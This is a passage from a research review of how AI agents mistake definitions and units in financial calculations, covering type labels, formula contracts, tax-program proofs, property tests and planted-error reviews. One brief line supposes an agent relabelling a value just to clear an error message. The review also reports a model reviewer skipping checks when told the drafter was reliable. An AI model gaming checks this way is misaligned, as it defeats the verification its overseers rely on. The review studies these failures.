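They argue that automatic labels are worthwhile if wrong labels are rarer than the errors they help to prevent. Using the 42.5% error rate from Chambers and Erwig's first test, they conclude that 57.5% of labels need to be right. Their guesses about dimensions were right 65.2% of the time, but their guesses about exact units fell short of the threshold. With the 9.7% error rate from the larger test, the requirement rises to 90.3%, and only the cautious method meets it. Both thresholds are rough because they compare a share of workbooks with a share of cells.

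With an agent, it matters most who or what applies the label. An agent that mistakes gross odds of 2 for net odds will label them as net odds, and the Kelly function will accept them. The definition error has become a labelling error, and the stake is as wrong as it would be without types. The label still helps a reviewer, who can see the agent's interpretation in one place and compare it with the bookmaker's description. A firm can gain more by attaching labels where the data enter the system, so that a feed of decimal odds always arrives as gross odds. It would still have to prevent the agent from relabelling a value just to clear an error message.

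### Tests on work by language models

Recent tests of how models handle units and conventions come from science and medicine rather than finance. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes an agent that looks for simple physical laws in experimental and simulated data. The agent first identifies the quantities in a problem, then checks their dimensions using a reference list of 247 physical quantities.

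In tests on ten physical systems, the agent recovered established scaling laws. Dimensional rules alone could not have produced these laws, because the rules allow infinitely many combinations of the same quantities. In one test, the agent used 483 simulations to choose among the dimensionally valid combinations and find what determines the speed of an electrically conducting fluid in a duct. It found that the magnetic field barely mattered over the range the simulations covered.

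Cheng and colleagues could build their reference list because physicists agree on the dimension of viscosity or magnetic field strength. A financial list would need more than dimensions. An entry stating that return on equity divides money per year by money would not reveal that an agent had used closing equity instead of average equity, since both are amounts of money. The entry would have to specify the average balance and, where practice varies, the convention.

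In medicine, *From Scores to Steps* (2025) uses a language model to look for unit errors in other models' calculations. The instructions to that language model include an example about creatinine, a waste product measured in blood to indicate how well the kidneys work. The patient's result is 134 micromoles per litre, but the formula expects milligrams per decilitre. The correct input is about 1.5, so entering 134 makes the input nearly 90 times too large.

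*From Scores to Steps* checks units separately from other questions. Its instructions tell the judge to ignore whether the formula is appropriate and whether the model took the right value from the patient's notes. A similar judge in finance could confirm that a balance is in millions of dollars without checking whether it is the balance the formula requires.

Physics has equivalents of the gross-odds mistake. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, used agents to collect published limits on how strongly dark matter can interact with ordinary matter. Some papers report a mixing parameter and others its square. Both are pure numbers, so a unit check cannot distinguish them. One paper gives a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻¹², whose square is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, so confusing the two would cause an error of twelve orders of magnitude.

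An agent running Claude Fable 5 read each paper's definitions and chose its own method. It matched the reference curve in 52.6% of 272 comparisons. A fixed procedure that used the same model and a register of conversion rules matched in 20.9% of 249. The gap suggests that a register can't replace reading how a source defines its numbers. It doesn't show that conversion rules are useless, because the two methods differed in many other ways. Between two runs of the agent on the same papers, the two largest changes came from different choices of physical scenario and scaling.

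### Which check catches which error

The table applies these rules to common financial mistakes, including several from earlier sections. Every row except the last assumes that all inputs are labeled correctly. "Units" includes dimensions, and "finer types" means separate types for quantities that share a dimension.

| Mistake | Do units catch it? | Do finer types catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate used with a count of months | Yes | Yes |
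| Daily volatility multiplied by 252 instead of √252 | Yes, if the tool allows half powers | Yes, under the same condition |
| Calendar days used for trading days in volatility | No | Yes |
| One quarter's revenue used with a 360-day year | Only if revenue is recorded per quarter | Yes |
| Full monthly salary entered for each payday | Only if pay is recorded per month or per payday | Yes |
| Price in ether treated as a price in dollars, as at Moonwell | Yes | Yes |
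| Total share capital used for newly issued shares | Only if changes are recorded per year | Yes |
| Percentage entered as a fraction | Only if percent counts as a unit | Yes |
| Gross odds used for net odds | No | Yes |
| Year-end balance used for an average | No | Yes |
| Book value used for market value | No | Yes |
| Purchase rate used for a cash advance | No | Yes |
| Margin on cost used for margin on price | No | Yes |
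| Retail-price response used for import-price response | No | Yes |
| Sum of two rates used for their average, as at JPMorgan | No | Only if averages have their own type |
| Free cash flow calculated under another convention | No | Only if each convention has its own type |
| Wrong quantity labelled as the right one | No | No |

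## Tools that check a calculation as it is made

Unit checks don't catch an agent that puts the right label on the wrong quantity. Running the calculation as a program prevents most arithmetic errors but not definition errors. Tools that store a written definition of each formula prevent many more unjustified numbers, but mainly on questions the stored definitions cover. The most direct way to expose a definition error is to run the whole calculation on a case with a known answer, which has to come from someone who did not share the agent's misreading.

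### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

The simplest tool is a program that the model writes and a computer runs, which helps even with simple arithmetic. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models placed bets in an invented currency, and in three runs their bets added up to about 0.2% more than they had. The paper recommends enforcing budget limits outside the model.

But arithmetic causes few of the failures described so far. Yang and colleagues studied agents that could already run Python, and calculation errors made up 2.6% of the failures they labelled. Calculation errors made up 14% of the credit card failures, but Hiray and colleagues report that some of these were calendar mistakes, such as assuming that a month has 30 days instead of 31. A program would repeat that mistake if the model wrote 30 into it.

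*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) shows which errors remain when a computer does the arithmetic. Its model wrote programs to answer FinQA questions about company filings. Of 100 errors, 9 came from retrieving the wrong facts and 7 from faulty or ambiguous questions and reference answers. The other 84 were logical errors, such as reporting a signed difference where the reference answer was an absolute one. These 84 probably include definition errors, but they also include disputes over conventions and number formats.

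Ko and colleagues measured the gain from programs directly by giving 250 clear questions from *FinanceReasoning* to several systems, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The silent-wrong rate is again a share of all questions.

| System | Right | Silent wrong | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works in text | 77.6% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| Model writes a program | 91.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Program, with retrieved formulas | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
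| Program, with retrieved formulas and written warnings | 92.0% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| VerifiQuant | 81.2% | 2.8% | 16.0% |

Running a program removed more than half of the silent wrong answers, and supplying formulas removed two thirds of the rest. Using a stronger model helped much less, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in text, still gave a wrong number on 15.2% of the questions.

The 2.4% reflects favourable conditions. The researchers built the formula library from the same 250 questions, so it always contained the right formula, and the search placed that formula among the top four results 94.8% of the time.

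### A contract for each formula

VerifiQuant, the system that Ko and colleagues designed, goes further by storing each formula in a "contract" with five kinds of content:

- when the formula applies and when it does not
- the inputs, with a type and unit for each
- the code that does the calculation
- limits that the inputs must satisfy
- choices that a question might leave open, and whether to stop or only warn when it does.

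One contract covers loans and takes three inputs: the principal, the annual interest rate and the term in years. Suppose its code calculates the monthly payment, and a borrower asks about a 30-year, $200,000 loan at 6%. The question goes through five steps.

1. **Scope.** A keyword search finds the four closest contracts. The model picks one, reports that none applies, or asks which measure the borrower wants.
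2. **Inputs.** The model matches the numbers to the inputs: 200,000, 0.06 and 30. Ordinary code then checks that nothing is missing.
3. **Limits.** Code rejects any interest rate of 1.0 or more. If the model had entered 6 instead of 0.06, the calculation would stop here instead of returning a payment of $100,000 a month.
4. **Open choices.** The model judges whether the question leaves open any choice listed in the contract. "6%" is clear, but a rate written as "0.5" could mean 0.5% or 50%. The payment would be $598 or $8,333, so the system requests clarification.
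5. **Calculation.** The contract's own code returns $1,199.10.

The model still does the matching in step 2 and can make a definition error there. Suppose the lender also quotes an annual percentage rate of 6.4%, which includes fees. If the model enters 0.064 as the interest rate, the monthly payment comes out at $1,251.01, about $52 too high. The rate is below the limit and clearly a percentage, so the calculation passes both checks. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that VerifiQuant does not check whether a number came from the right field in the source. A contract could prevent this mistake only if it included a warning about the two rates.

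The contracts can also be wrong. A language model wrote all 250 of them, using three calls for each, and VerifiQuant does not check their correctness when it runs. Automatic audits caught three contracts that returned a whole series instead of one number. Another contract marks an input as optional although the calculation needs it. A wrong definition in a contract would affect every calculation that uses it, though a reviewer would have to correct it only once.

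### Questions that should not get a number

On clear questions, contracts gave no fewer silent wrong answers than retrieved formulas, whose rate was 2.4%. They do better when a question does not justify a single number. Ko and colleagues turned clear questions into 80 traps by removing an input, inserting a value outside a contract's limits, deleting the words that settled a convention, or asking for something unsupported. The false numeric acceptance rate is the share of traps on which a system still gives a number. If a convention affects only how to interpret the number, an answer with a suitable warning does not count as a false acceptance.

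The table compares VerifiQuant with two of the program-writing systems. The "written warnings" are instructions in the prompt that describe the same kinds of problem and tell the model when to refuse or ask.

| Problem planted in the question | Retrieved formulas | Formulas and written warnings | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention left open | 95% | 80% | 21.7% |
| Value outside the limits | 90% | 30% | 8.3% |
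| Input missing | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Unsupported request | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| All traps | 48.8% | 27.5% | 10.4% |

One trap was a question about a share's weekly gain. The closing price was $165, but the researchers had changed the opening price from $150 to $2.50. Both program-writing systems reported a gain of 6,500%. VerifiQuant stopped because the contract flags changes above 200%. That limit would not have caught an opening price of $100, which gives a plausible gain of 65% instead of the correct 10%.

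The low rate for missing inputs suggests that models notice a missing number without much help. They are far worse at noticing a missing convention, which leaves no visible gap. VerifiQuant's own 10% rate on missing inputs overstates its errors, because two of those traps removed a share count for which the contract has a valid default, and the rate is zero without them.

In a further experiment, the model read the contents of the contracts as text, one step at a time, but wrote its own program. This version gave a number on 8.8% of the traps, which is not significantly different from VerifiQuant's 10.4%. The improvement therefore comes from reading the declared definitions in separate steps rather than from running the contract's code. Running the code does help with clear questions. VerifiQuant answered 84.0% of them, compared with 74.8% for the text version, whose programs often failed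 to run.

### The price of refusing

VerifiQuant declined 16% of the clear questions, while the program with retrieved formulas declined under 1%. It was also slightly slower, at 12.2 seconds per question instead of 10.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many real questions resemble the traps. If t is the share that do, the rates of unjustified or wrong numbers are

VerifiQuant: 2.8%(1 − t) + 10.4%t

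Formulas and written warnings: 0.9%(1 − t) + 27.5%t

VerifiQuant gives fewer bad numbers than the system with written warnings only if more than 10% of questions have such problems. The threshold is about 1% when VerifiQuant is compared with a system that uses retrieved formulas alone.

Nobody has measured t, and the traps are a poor way to estimate it. Each trap breaks a rule stated in one of VerifiQuant's own contracts, so the test measures how well the system applies its rules, not whether those rules cover users' problems. The contracts also reflect the test questions they came from, and 86 of the 250 contain a number from their question.

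Ko and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 80 queries that other AI models had written in more natural language. Five people with financial training, who had not seen the systems' outputs, judged how each query should be handled and decided that 46 should not get a plain number. VerifiQuant gave a number for 4 of these and the system with written warnings did so for 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

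VerifiQuant also did well for the wrong reason. It declined 42 of the 46, but in 28 cases only because it found no suitable contract. In the 20 cases where the annotators said an input was missing, VerifiQuant requested it in 5, and the system with written warnings did so in 16. VerifiQuant's check for open conventions did not stop any of the 10 queries that needed clarification, although VerifiQuant asked which measure the user wanted in three of them. It answered only 7 of the 34 queries that should have been answered with a number.

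The tradeoff between avoiding wrong answers and losing correct ones is worse for formulas outside VerifiQuant's library. The researchers removed most of the contracts and repeated 199 questions whose formulas were no longer covered. The program-writing system got 95.0% right and 4.5% wrong. VerifiQuant got 7.0% right and 4.0% wrong, and declined the rest. It lost nearly all the correct answers without meaningfully reducing the wrong ones, and over a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

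Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may detect more open conventions without help. With written warnings, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better but still gave a number on 68.3% of the open-convention traps, compared with 13.3% for VerifiQuant on the same model.

Ko and colleagues also tried using agreement among five runs to decide when to answer. With the threshold set so that the model answered 84% of the clear questions, it still gave wrong numbers for 6.4% of all questions. The runs agreed unanimously on 210 of the 250 questions, so agreement gave little basis for choosing which to answer. This version had no formula library, so comparing its error rate with VerifiQuant's 2.8% is biased in VerifiQuant's favour.

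### Fixed programs for bank deposits

A firm that sells a narrow range of products can write the calculations itself instead of asking a model to generate them. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes such a system for Indian fixed deposits, which are savings accounts with a set term. Language models interpret the customer's query and plan the calculation. Ordinary programs then look up the rate, count the days, compound the interest and apply tax and withdrawal rules.

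The system answered 95.5% of 101 calculation queries correctly. With the formulas and rate tables in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7%, Gemini 3 70.3% and GPT-5.3 45.1%. The researchers compiled the test with their own system in mind. They tuned the system on 21 development queries and say that the results exclude these. But the overall score covers all 126 queries in the set, so it includes some used for tuning unless the development queries came from elsewhere.

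Parekh and colleagues call every wrong number an "arithmetic hallucination", even when the model chose the wrong interest rate or day count. For example, a deposit of 1,000,000 rupees at 7% for 100 days earns 19,178 rupees if the interest is divided by 365 days, and 19,126 if it is divided by 366. Both calculations are correct arithmetic, but only one follows the bank's rule. The test allows an error of only one rupee, so an answer with the wrong day count fails.

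Exact arithmetic is not enough. When the researchers replaced the system's language model with the smaller Llama-8B and kept the calculation programs, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 68.8%. The programs still calculated correctly, so the extra failures must have come from interpreting the query or planning the calculation. Removing the programs' rule for interest periods that cross a year boundary left only 12 of the 25 affected queries correct. Most of the system's advantage may therefore come from people having encoded the bank's conventions correctly.

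The system was weaker when no fixed program fitted the request. It scored 58.3% on queries about patterns in the rate tables, below all three commercial models.

### Checking equations while the model reasons

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes software that checks each equation as a model writes it. The software extracts the equation and compares the numerical values of its two sides. If they differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after that step, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue.

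This method raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4, 3.0 and 5.6 percentage points on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. The same three researchers had created the benchmark, which suits the method because its solutions are mostly equations. They suggest using the method for financial arithmetic but have not tested that.

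The method would not catch the Kelly mistake. If the agent writes 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4, the two sides are equal. The error is in the earlier line b = 2, which the software skips because it treats an equation with a single symbol on one side as a definition. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that valid calculations based on a mistaken premise can escape detection.

### Tax rules and formal proof

Tax is a good test of encoded definitions because the government publishes an instruction for nearly every box on a form. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms into programs with a separate function for each box. Software ran the programs on completed sample returns, and the model rewrote any function that produced a wrong value. The final test used returns that accountants had prepared for another team's benchmark.

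GPT-6 got 66% of tax returns entirely right when it filled them in directly using web search. Its programs for the 2025 tax year got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64% directly and 52.5% with its first programs. Box-by-box repairs raised the programs' score to 85%, but it reached 95% when Claude debugged them in its own way. The direct scores are all multiples of 2% and the program scores are all multiples of 2.5%, so the two methods were probably tested on different numbers of returns.

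Han and colleagues then looked for errors that the sample returns had missed. They picked 50 boxes at random and tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function for each one always gave the same result as a reference version. The programs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof succeeded for 43 boxes. For the other seven, Anthropic's Claude Code found inputs on which the two versions gave different results.

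Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of the seven disagreements, or 12% of the sample. Yet its repaired programs had filled in about 98% of boxes correctly on the test returns, probably because those returns exercised only 73% of the alternative paths through the forms and so never used some of the faulty rules. The seventh error was in the reference version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. If Opus 5.5 had made the same mistake, a proof that the two programs agree would not have revealed it.

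Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three ways of calculating tax in 100 invented cases from a dataset that two of them had helped create. The table gives the results for GPT-5. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
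| Model calculates the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Model translates the law and the facts into a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People translate the law, model translates the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Human-encoded rules gave the best result, although the model also saw five similar cases that people had translated. The reference answers came from the same encoded rules, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the rules.

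Requiring two methods to agree removed more errors. The older GPT-4.1 got 52 cases wrong when it calculated directly and 8 wrong when it used the human-encoded rules. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted only answers on which both methods agreed, 47 were right and none were wrong, but 53 cases got no answer. With only 47 accepted answers, their true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

Formal proof is also used in financial mathematics. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) contains 804 results and records how closely each formal statement matches the original claim. *EconCSLib* (2026), a similar project for economics, explains that such a record matters because the computer guarantees the proof, but a person must check that the definitions say what they should. For example, a proof that p − (1 − p)/b maximises growth when b is the net odds would remain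 valid even if an agent entered the gross odds.

### Testing the Kelly stake on a known case

A property test can check a calculation without a reference answer. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The property is a rule that every correct output satisfies, the generator produces many valid inputs, and the oracle checks whether each output satisfies the rule.

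A useful check on the Kelly fraction is that it should be zero for a bet with no edge. A contract that costs $0.50 and pays $1 has no edge if the chance of winning is 50%. The correct net odds are 1, so the stake is 0.5 − 0.5/1 = 0. An agent that enters the gross odds of 2 gets 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 0.25 and stakes a quarter of the money on a bet that earns nothing on average.

The test works at other prices too. For a contract with price q, the gross odds are 1/q, so the wrong stake is

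f = p − (1 − p)q

When p equals q, the bet has no edge, but the wrong formula gives a stake of q². That is 81% at a price of $0.90 and only 1% at $0.10. A test that used only cheap contracts and allowed small deviations could miss the mistake, so the generator should cover the whole range of prices.

Other reasonable properties do not expose the error:

| Test at a price of $0.50 | Correct version | Gross-odds version | Exposes the mistake? |
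|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win (p = 1) | Stakes 100% | Stakes 100% | No |
| Certain loss (p = 0) | No bet | No bet | No |
| Higher chance of winning | Higher stake | Higher stake | No |
| No edge (p = 0.5) | No bet | Stakes 25% | Yes |
| Losing bet (p = 0.4) | No bet | Stakes 10% | Yes |

Naziri and colleagues give a similar example from sorting. A test that checks only whether a list is in order will accept a program that loses some of the items.

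The test should start from the market price and the probability, and check the final stake. Calling the Kelly function directly with b = 1 and p = 0.5 would miss the mistake, because the formula is correct and returns zero. The agent makes the mistake earlier, when it converts the price into b. The test still works for an agent that stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet, like the one in *Beyond Forecasting*. The wrong version of such an agent would stake 6.25% instead of zero.

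A reviewer can test return on equity the same way, by changing only the opening balance. With a profit of $15 million and closing equity of $120 million, raising opening equity from $80 million to $100 million should lower the return from 15% to 13.6%. An agent that uses only the closing balance reports 12.5% both times.

### Comparing related cases in tax

Tax software is harder to check because the right answer for a complicated return may be unknown. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) introduced a way to test it without that answer, by comparing its results for similar taxpayers. For example, if two people differ only in income, the one who earns more should not owe less.

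Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, show how a wrong program can pass that test. Under the tax brackets in their example, someone with $20,000 of taxable income owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A program that charges 12% on everything gives $2,400, but it still charges more tax on higher incomes, so it passes the first test. The researchers therefore also test whether the rate rises when income crosses into a higher bracket. The flat-rate program fails this second test.

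Even a carefully written property can be wrong. One formula in the paper is meant to reject flat taxes, but it requires two measured tax rates to differ by less than 12 percentage points. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so a program that wrongly applies one passes the check.

### Simulating the bets

The no-edge test does not check the size of the stake when there is an edge. The popular share-investment formula that Bochman criticised passes the test because, like the correct formula, it gives zero for an even chance of gaining or losing 20%. A simulation can check the size by playing the same long series of random bets with different stakes and finding the stake that makes the money grow fastest, which should be the Kelly stake.

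For the $0.50 contract with a 60% chance of winning, a 20% stake should perform better than a 10% or 30% stake, and the 40% stake calculated from gross odds should do much worse.

A short simulation can mislead. After 100 bets, the 40% stake is ahead of the 20% stake if at least 66 bets win, which happens about 13% of the time. After 1,000 bets, it is ahead only if at least 652 win, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. A computer can run thousands of bets in well under a second, so there is little reason to stop at 100. But even a long simulation assumes the 60% chance of winning, so it cannot be used to check whether that forecast is any good.

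### Who supplies the property

A simulation can also repeat the error it should catch. If the agent that misread the odds writes the simulation, it may credit a profit of $2 per dollar on each win instead of $1. The best stake at that payout is 40%, so the simulation would confirm the wrong answer. Like the checks in MBABench-2.0 that could never fail, it would show only that the agent's work is internally consistent.

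Language models can write useful properties, though *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes research in which many of the properties written by older models were false or trivial, such as checking that an output has the right type. Naziri and colleagues had newer models test ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers. They reported 136 bugs that nobody else had reported, and the programs' maintainers have so far confirmed 65 and rejected 3.

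False alarms remain a problem. The developers of one tool in that study had earlier reviewed 50 of its most promising alarms and judged 28 to be real bugs. None of these tests involved financial calculations.

Naziri and colleagues found that the documentation stated the property for 78% of the tests they examined. People had written that documentation independently of the tests. An agent that builds a new financial model often writes both the code and its explanation, so a property taken from the explanation would repeat any misunderstanding in the code.

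The property should therefore come from the exchange's payout rules, the loan agreement or the person who requested the calculation. Finding it there takes less expertise than checking the formula. A reviewer who has never heard of the Kelly fraction can work out that a $0.50 contract with an even chance of paying $1 earns nothing on average. The reviewer can then ask why the agent proposes to stake a quarter of the money on it.

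## How well people and models find planted errors

Tests with planted errors have to count false alarms as well as the errors found, because a reviewer who flagged everything would find every error. In recent tests, the best models found nearly all the errors in self-contained calculations, while experts who checked an AI system's ratings found 44% of the errors. But these tests contain few definition errors, and models that did very well overall missed some of them.

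### What the tests planted

The most detailed test comes from medical physics. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) asked 12 models to check calculations such as how much radiation a machine should deliver. Half the calculations were correct and half contained one planted error. Each model checked every calculation in two separate queries. Both queries included the inputs, but one showed a colleague's full working and the other showed only the colleague's result.

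Two tests use business figures. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, planted 12 errors in a computer chip factory's profit and loss spreadsheet and gave the spreadsheet to 20 models. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in short briefs on companies' revenue, net income and operating margin, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check the briefs against the companies' filings.

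Other researchers planted errors in long documents. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) used papers about AI. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, experts inserted a contradiction into each technical document. The reviewers in *EduPanel* (2026) were human experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong.

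| Test | Planted errors | What the reviewer saw | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusrat | 150 | Inputs and full working | 69% to 100% | 0% to 67% of correct work |
| Nusrat | The same 150 | Inputs and result only | 90% to 100% | 0% to 85% of correct work |
| Thorne | 12 | Whole spreadsheet | 17% to 100% | Not reported |
| Lijo | One in each of 25 briefs | Brief, with all source lines available | 100% | None in 20 correct briefs |
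| Litvak | 100 | Whole papers | 30% to 71% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | Whole papers | 60% | 17% of flags on real papers |
| *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* | One per document | Whole documents | 64% (GPT-5) | 31% of flags on 50 papers |
| *EduPanel* | Ratings 2 to 4 points wrong | AI system's ratings | 44% | 10% of correct ratings |

None of these reviewers had a reference solution, unlike the model that grades *MBABench-2.0*.

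The last column contains two different measures. The share of flags that are false depends on how many errors there are, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a workbook has 1,000 formulas, 10 of which are wrong. In Nusrat's test, Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors and flagged 4% of the correct results when it saw only the results. At those rates, it would raise about 10 real alarms and 40 false ones in this workbook. With the working shown, its false-alarm rate was 1.3%, which would mean about 13 false alarms.

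Acting on a false alarm can add an error to correct work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised a total of 71 false alarms when given only the result, and all 71 came with a wrong correction.

Of the models Thorne tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors, GPT-4o mini found two, and the average was eight. The better models usually noticed faulty cell references, but many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. People, by contrast, tend to catch slips more often than errors of logic. Some of the 12 errors were only spelling mistakes, so the score doesn't purely measure how well a model checks calculations. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

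A second spreadsheet of Thorne's is more relevant to definition errors. Its formulas classify triangles and refer to each side by name. Two of the four planted errors made a formula return the wrong side, and no model found or fixed either. A formula that names the wrong side still calculates without warning, as does one that uses a closing balance instead of an average balance.

### What the working hides

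Only 34 of Nusrat's 150 errors (23%) were arithmetic slips, so a tool that redid the arithmetic in each line would miss more than three quarters of them. The results for GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, show how the type of error interacts with what a reviewer sees:

| Type of error | Planted | Found with working shown | Found from result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor left out | 44 | 33 | 44 |
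| Wrong formula or quantity | 58 | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong unit | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Arithmetic slip | 34 | 33 | 34 |

Luna missed a quarter of the omitted factors when it was given the colleague's steps, but found all of them when it was given only the result, because it could not then simply follow those steps. Omissions are also hard to find in documents. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were passages deleted from a paper.

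Hiding the working also led some models to flag more correct results as errors. Luna flagged 18 of the 150 correct results, compared with 5 when it saw the working. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b went from 7 false alarms to 37. The five strongest models had no more than 4% false alarms either way.

Seven of the planted errors are especially relevant because they changed which quantity the colleague reported. In some, the colleague gave the radiation for a whole course of treatment instead of a single session, such as 4,000 units when each of 20 sessions needs 200. That number is correct for the course, and the query that showed only the result did not include which quantity the colleague was supposed to report.

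Nusrat noticed this flaw after the tests and also reports the results without those seven items. Comparing the two sets of results shows that GPT-6.1 Sol accepted five of the seven and Luna accepted six. Sol found every other planted error from the result alone, and when it saw the working, it also caught the five it had accepted. A reviewer who receives a number without its definition can therefore approve the wrong quantity even after calculating correctly.

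### Errors with small effects

When shown the working, Luna found 93% of the errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but only 64% (14 of 22) of those that changed it by less than 5%. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 83%. Not every model found small errors harder to detect, and Luna found 91% of them when shown only the result.

People also missed small errors more often than large ones in *EduPanel*. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Even when they disagreed with a wrong rating, they rarely changed their own.

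Many definition errors are this small. Charging the hedge fund's management fee on the wrong balance changed the investors' return by 2.1%, and using the wrong valuation date lowered the business's valuation by about 4%. A high overall detection rate is weak evidence that reviewers find such small errors if most of the planted errors are large. In Nusrat's test, 85% of the planted errors changed the result by at least 5%. A rule that flagged unusually high or low results, without doing any calculation, would have caught 37% of the errors while flagging 5% of correct results.

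The test did not include the smallest definition errors because Nusrat planted only errors that moved the result beyond the allowed margin of 0.5% or 1%. Applying the purchase rate to the credit card cash advance changed the answer by 0.4%, so that error would not have qualified.

Errors can also cancel out. Of the seven answers that Luna got right on the hardest calibration problems, four contained the same two mistakes. When Nusrat recreated these mistakes on a public example, one lowered the dose by about 0.5% and the other raised it by 0.8% to 1.0%. Together they left the dose within the 0.5% margin, so a reviewer who compared only final results would have missed both mistakes. Either one could cause a larger error when the other does not offset it.

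### Whether reviewers look at all

A reviewer can miss an error just by not opening the source. In Lijo's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. It found 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Some of these planted errors were definition errors, such as using a year-to-date figure for one quarter or the wrong numerator in a profit margin. For most error types, the reviewer corrected 44% to 67% of the errors when allowed one to nine lookups. It corrected 89% of the figures taken from another company, which were easier to spot because the same number appeared twice in the brief.

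Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, along with a claimed error rate for the drafter. When told the true rate of 30%, the reviewer let no errors through. When told 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the briefs and let 9 of the 12 errors through. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed track record as unverified barely helped, and 7 errors still got through. In all three versions, the reviewer corrected every wrong figure whose source line it looked up.

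Lijo also calculates how many drafts a firm must check before it can stop. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, it must find no errors in about 3/q drafts of the same kind. For a rate of 1%, that means about 300 drafts.

People can also rely too heavily on a model. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, in 30.9 minutes. In a third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, only 60.0% were right. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could later catch and fix a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

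Financial analysts may have a similar problem. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate after the data provider FactSet integrated generative AI. Machine forecasts based on essentially the same information did not get worse, so the paper attributes the decline to limits on how much information people can process. The study observed real forecasts rather than planting errors, so the cause is less certain.

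Trust in a number can also depend on its source rather than its accuracy. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that use AI settled on a patent value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when that figure came from an AI system than when it came from a person. But Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, reports that auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice that drew on AI.

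Tools can make checking easier, but the gains so far are small. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an interface that explained an AI agent's steps in place and let users explore alternatives. The 16 participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with it, compared with 1.75 in an ordinary interface. Their task success rates were similar, at 53% and 50%.

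That interface changed several things at once, so the result does not show whether a fluent explanation makes people more or less likely to notice an error. The omissions that Luna missed suggest that working can mislead a model when it looks complete. The same may be true of people, but *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that there has been little research on how everyday users check AI output.

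### Does a second model share the misunderstanding?

A second model's review helps only if that model doesn't misread the definition in the same way. Nusrat tested this with an error from radiotherapy. A beam weakens with distance, and the machine's stated output applies at a point slightly farther from the source than the treatment point, for example at 101.5 cm rather than 100 cm. The beam is then (101.5/100)², or about 1.03, times as strong at the treatment point, so someone who uses the stated output without this correction delivers about 3% too much radiation.

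Under the repair rule this is a definition error, because the formula works once the output refers to the right point. Six models each calculated 20 such cases and then reviewed versions with and without the error:

| Model | Own calculations right | Errors found, working shown | Errors found, result only | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
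| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
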